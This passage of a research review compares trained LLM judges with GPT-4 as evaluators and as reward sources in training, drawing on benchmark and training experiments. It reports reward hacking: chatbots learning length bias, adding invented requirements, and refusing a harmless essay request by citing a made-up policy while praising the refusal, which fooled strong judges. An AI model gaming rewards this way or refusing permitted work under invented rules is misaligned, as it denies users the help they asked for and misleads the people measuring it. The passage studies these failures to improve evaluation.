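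Malik and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of training data can greatly change a reward model's Focus score. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter seed on two different sets of preferences. One set gave scores of 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, and the other gave 71.3 and 74.3. Anyone who tests a judge trained on rewritten prompts should report all six domain scores and an average that excludes Focus, because a 24-point gain in Focus alone would raise the overall average by 4 points.

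Factuality would be more informative. Its bad answers address the right question but contain errors, some of them deliberately subtle and buried in the text. Rewritten prompts and wrong solutions to mathematics problems give a judge little direct training on such errors.

A judge that compares two answers also needs a procedure for choosing among four. The simplest is a knockout, which compares the answers in two pairs and then compares the winners. The good answer has to win twice, so if the judge is right with probability p each time and the comparisons are independent, it picks the good answer with probability p². Matching GPT-4o's 64.9% would take an accuracy of about 81% per comparison. The Ties domain needs a different approach because its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether a model scores all of them above the wrong answers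 without strongly favoring any one correct answer. A judge that must always name a winner can't show that two answers are about equally good, but the version of J1 that scores answers separately could.

### Long answers and more than two choices

Huang and colleagues found that some trained judges fail at tasks only slightly different from the one they trained on. The answers in their March 2026 benchmark average about 3,000 tokens. In four of its five areas (question answering, retrieval, chat and writing), a judge must either pick the best of four answers or score each one separately. The researchers tested three open judges trained mainly to compare pairs of answers. Many of the judges' responses did not give an answer in the required form.

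| Judge | Picking from four: score | Picking from four: invalid | Scoring separately: score | Scoring separately: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 51.6 | 23.3% | 37.1 | 46.7% |
| Selene-1-Mini, 8B | 57.3 | 7.9% | 25.6 | 71.2% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 25.1 | 68.8% | 24.3 | 73.9% |

Selene, an 8-billion-parameter judge, did about as well as GPT-4o at picking the best of four answers. GPT-4o's scores in the same four areas average about 56 when weighted by the number of items. Huang and colleagues conclude that judges like these can hardly be used to pick the best of several answers, which seems too strong for Selene. The other two judges scored low partly because they judged poorly and partly because they failed to follow the format. A developer could avoid the format failures by having them compare two answers at a time in a knockout.

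They did not test the Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner or J1, but all three also learned by comparing pairs of answers. J1 also has a version that scores each answer separately, but one score per answer is not enough for close comparisons. With one score per answer, the 70B model ranked only 50.6% of the pairs in PPE Preference correctly, partly because of ties. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised this to 65.1%, still slightly below the 66.3% that the pairwise version of J1 gets from one comparison.

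Untrained models also do worse when they score answers one at a time. On Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4o's overall result falls from 60.9 to 41.1, and Claude Opus 4's from 74.4 to 58.9. Huang and colleagues count ties as failures, and they found that language models often give the same score to answers of similar quality.

Length may also be a problem for trained judges. Huang and colleagues trained judges on answers of different lengths and found that those trained on longer answers tended to do better on their benchmark, while scalar reward models were hardly affected. J1's training allowed at most 4,096 tokens of input, but the two answers in an average Long-form RewardBench pair total about 5,900 tokens. Long reports would therefore be longer than any text J1 was trained on, and the scores in its paper don't measure how well it would judge them.

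## Whether equal accuracy means the judge can replace GPT-4 in use

A judge that matches GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark can still be a poor replacement for it in some jobs. Developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several answers, and to supply the reward when they train another model. Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well a judge picks answers, but a poor one to how well it works in training. Of the three judges, only the Self-Taught Evaluator appears in published tests of this kind, and those tests don't include GPT-4 in the same role.

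### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose chatbots X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and X's answer is better on 60 of them. Two judges each pick the better answer on 70 of the prompts. The first judge makes its 30 mistakes at random, so about 18 fall on prompts where X's answer is better and about 12 on prompts where Y's is. It gives X about 54 wins and Y about 46, which is the right order. The second judge is wrong only when Y's answer is worse but longer, so all 30 of its mistakes favor Y. It gives X 30 wins and Y 70, which puts the worse chatbot first.

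The difference between random and consistent mistakes matters even more in training. Random mistakes push the trained model in different directions and partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, so they mostly just slow training. A judge that consistently rewards length trains the model to write longer answers. The model then produces more of the pairs that the judge gets wrong. If their share rises from 30% to 60%, the judge's accuracy on the model's answers falls from 70% to 40%, while its benchmark score stays the same. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns higher rewards without giving better answers.

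### Ranking models

Judges can rank models well even when they are often wrong about single answers. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, from LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, compares judges' accuracy on individual human votes with their rank correlation. Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of 20 chatbots matches the order from people's votes, and a score of 100 means the two orders are identical.

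| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 |

The Skywork model ranks the chatbots almost as well as GPT-4o does, although it is 11 points less accurate on single votes. The larger J1 is 66.3% accurate on PPE's human votes. In LMArena's results, judges and reward models with accuracies between 65% and 67% have rank correlations from 85 to 97, so J1's accuracy doesn't show whether it could replace GPT-4o on a leaderboard. A developer could find out by running J1 on the same votes and comparing its ranking of the chatbots with people's.

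### Picking the best of several answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested the Self-Taught Evaluator and nine other judges on this task. Eight models each wrote ten answers to prompts in mathematics, code and instruction following. Judges that compare pairs went through all 45 pairs for each prompt, and the answer with the most wins was their pick. The score is

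helpfulness = (result with the judge's picks − result with default answers) / (best possible result − result with default answers)

The default answer is the one a model gives with random sampling turned off. A judge scores 0 if its picks are no better than the defaults and 1 if it always picks the best answer.

The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 0.095, so it captured about a tenth of the possible improvement. Picking at random scored −0.193, and the best scalar reward model scored 0.113. Two other 70-billion-parameter judges, Skywork-Critic and Salesforce's SFR judge, scored 0.177 and 0.171. They also beat the Self-Taught Evaluator on RewardBench, which therefore ranks these three judges in the right order.

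RewardBench is less informative about small judges. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic is only about 4 points behind the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but it scored 0.039 in Zhou and colleagues' test. They suggest this is because RewardBench often pairs answers from different models, which a judge can tell apart by style, while all ten answers in their test come from one model. They also found that on mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat the much simpler method of taking the most common final answer.

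Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with 113 reward models. Each picked the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that accuracy benchmarks are useful for choosing a model to pick answers, although a high correlation is easier to get when scores vary as widely as these did.

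### Training a model and asking people to compare

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a chatbot with it and ask people whether the chatbot improved. Frick and colleagues did this with nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and one of the others became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

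The nine trained copies and three untrained Llama models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and received 12,190 blind votes. The best copy scored 1216, the worst 1172 and the untrained original 1178. On the usual Elo scale, a 44-point lead means people would prefer the best copy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

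Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in people's votes. Frick and colleagues describe the correlation as negative but show its size only in a chart. With only nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.67 to be statistically significant. The nine also had similar RewardBench scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The safest reading is that RewardBench scores could not show which of several good reward models was best to train with, not that a high score does harm.

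Their own benchmark, PPE, did better, with a correlation of 0.77. But for nine models the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they had compared many possible measures. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Rank correlation over the 20 chatbots barely predicted the outcome. The copy trained with the Skywork model, which had ranked the chatbots so well, scored only 1173.

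### When the reward model comes from a different lineage

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model being trained keeps generating new answers and the reward model scores them. They again trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. They all raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 68. Three others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, from about 70 to 73, but they raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The highest-scoring model was the best of the 17 at picking answers, yet it gave the smallest improvement of these three. Tulu and Llama Instruct share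 a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small difference in lineage seems to matter.

The correlations below are calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues publish for each of the 17 reward models, three of which they trained badly on purpose.

| Benchmark and use | All 17 | Without the three bad ones | Only the nine from the Tulu family with similar prompts |
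|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, picking answers | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| RewardBench 2, picking answers | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RewardBench, PPO | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |

Both benchmarks can identify a reward model that would ruin the training. Among working reward models, benchmark scores have a strong negative correlation with PPO results, mainly because the high scorers had a different lineage or had trained on different prompts. Excluding those models leaves almost no correlation.

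Lineage probably doesn't explain Frick and colleagues' negative correlation, though. One of their reward models was built on Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as the chatbot being trained, yet the copy of the chatbot trained with it scored no better than the untrained original. It is also unclear whether lineage matters as much for judges that write out their reasoning, because all 17 models in the PPO experiment were scalar reward models.

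### The Self-Taught Evaluator as a training judge

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper from Meta and two universities, used the Self-Taught Evaluator to build training data, as Wang and colleagues had suggested. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers per prompt and the judge picked the best and worst. The model was then trained on those pairs with DPO. The researchers repeated the procedure with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, as the judge. The table shows the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval with each judge, adjusted for answer length.

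| Judge used in training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 24.9 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| ArmoRM | 24.9 | 35.3 | 43.2 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator works as a training judge, since using it raised the win rate by up to 18.7 points. But ArmoRM, a much smaller reward model, did better in every round. When the trained model wrote out private thoughts before answering, the best win rate was again higher with ArmoRM, at 51.1 compared with 47.6 for the Self-Taught Evaluator. The Self-Taught Evaluator also takes far more computation, because comparing eight answers in pairs, in both orders, requires 56 written judgments per prompt, while ArmoRM needs eight scores.

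A version of GPT-4 Turbo decided the AlpacaEval win rates, so they measure how often it chose the trained model's answers. People may see less improvement. In Frick and colleagues' study, the copy trained with ArmoRM scored only 11 points above the original in human votes on Chatbot Arena, which is equivalent to beating the original about 52% of the time. That experiment used a newer Llama model and only one round of training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

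### Training against judges that reason

EvalPlanner and J1 write longer reasoning than the Self-Taught Evaluator, which might make them harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites both and notes that earlier work had tested such judges on benchmarks without systematically studying their effect in training. It reports a controlled experiment with similar judges, though not with those two.

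OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used GRPO to train three chatbots against each small judge. The reference judge then scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how closely two sets of scores match, multiplied by 100.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Chatbots' scores from the reference judge |
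|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell by the end of training |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

In all three cases, the small judge's scores for the chatbots kept rising during training. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite outcomes according to the reference judge, and the judge with the highest agreement was among the failures. J1's training most resembles the 8B judge's, because both used reinforcement learning without first copying another model's reasoning. The larger J1 starts from a much bigger model and uses different labels, so it might be more reliable for training chatbots, but its benchmark scores don't show whether it is.

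Even the apparent success was reward hacking. When asked for 350 words about habits that lead to success, a Llama-3.1-8B chatbot trained against the 4B judge refused, cited an invented policy against such essays, and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found the same behavior in the more than 100 examples they checked. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt several times to warn against this trick.

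GPT-4.1, a newer relative of the GPT-4 models, was fooled too. As one of the standard judges for the Arena-Hard benchmark, it gave this chatbot 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second chatbot, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, where GPT-4.1's answers score 60.6%. The second chatbot added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real and mark the competing answer down. Replacing GPT-4 with a trained judge may therefore add risks, but GPT-4 isn't safe to use as a reward either.

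### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reaching the right verdict by bad reasoning may be a warning sign in a judge. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3-8B chatbot with RRM-32B as the judge and another with Qwen3-14B. The two judges' accuracies differ by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose in both runs, but on independent tests the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

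The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B reached 59% of its correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In a typical case, the judge would prefer a kind, helpful answer because it uses bullet points. A chatbot trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of becoming kinder.

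Across seven judges, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained chatbot's results, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons were also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. Much of this contrast depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, which is still better but by a smaller margin. Gemini, which checked the reasons, also wrote the reference explanations, so it may have rejected some good reasons that differed from its own.

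This finding matters for J1 and EvalPlanner because their training rewards depend only on the final verdict. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this kind of reward, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The 8B version showed no such increase on that benchmark. A developer could run the same check on J1's judgments before using J1 in training.

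### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks take much less computing time than training experiments. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter one. One of Liu, Yu and colleagues' training runs with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, not counting evaluation. Other researchers can also check a benchmark score on the same pairs, whereas human votes depend on who visited the site that week.

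Benchmarks cost little to run, so they make a good first filter. Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad reward models. The worst scored 21.9 on RewardBench, and training a chatbot with it using PPO cut the chatbot's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. Screening the reward model on the benchmark first would have prevented that drop. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training.

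A developer who wants to replace GPT-4 in training with a judge that passes this filter could train two copies of the same chatbot, one with each judge, and have people compare the answers blind. About 1,000 votes would measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Someone should also read a sample of answers from several stages of training, because the invented policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment fooled two strong judges but were obvious to a human reader.
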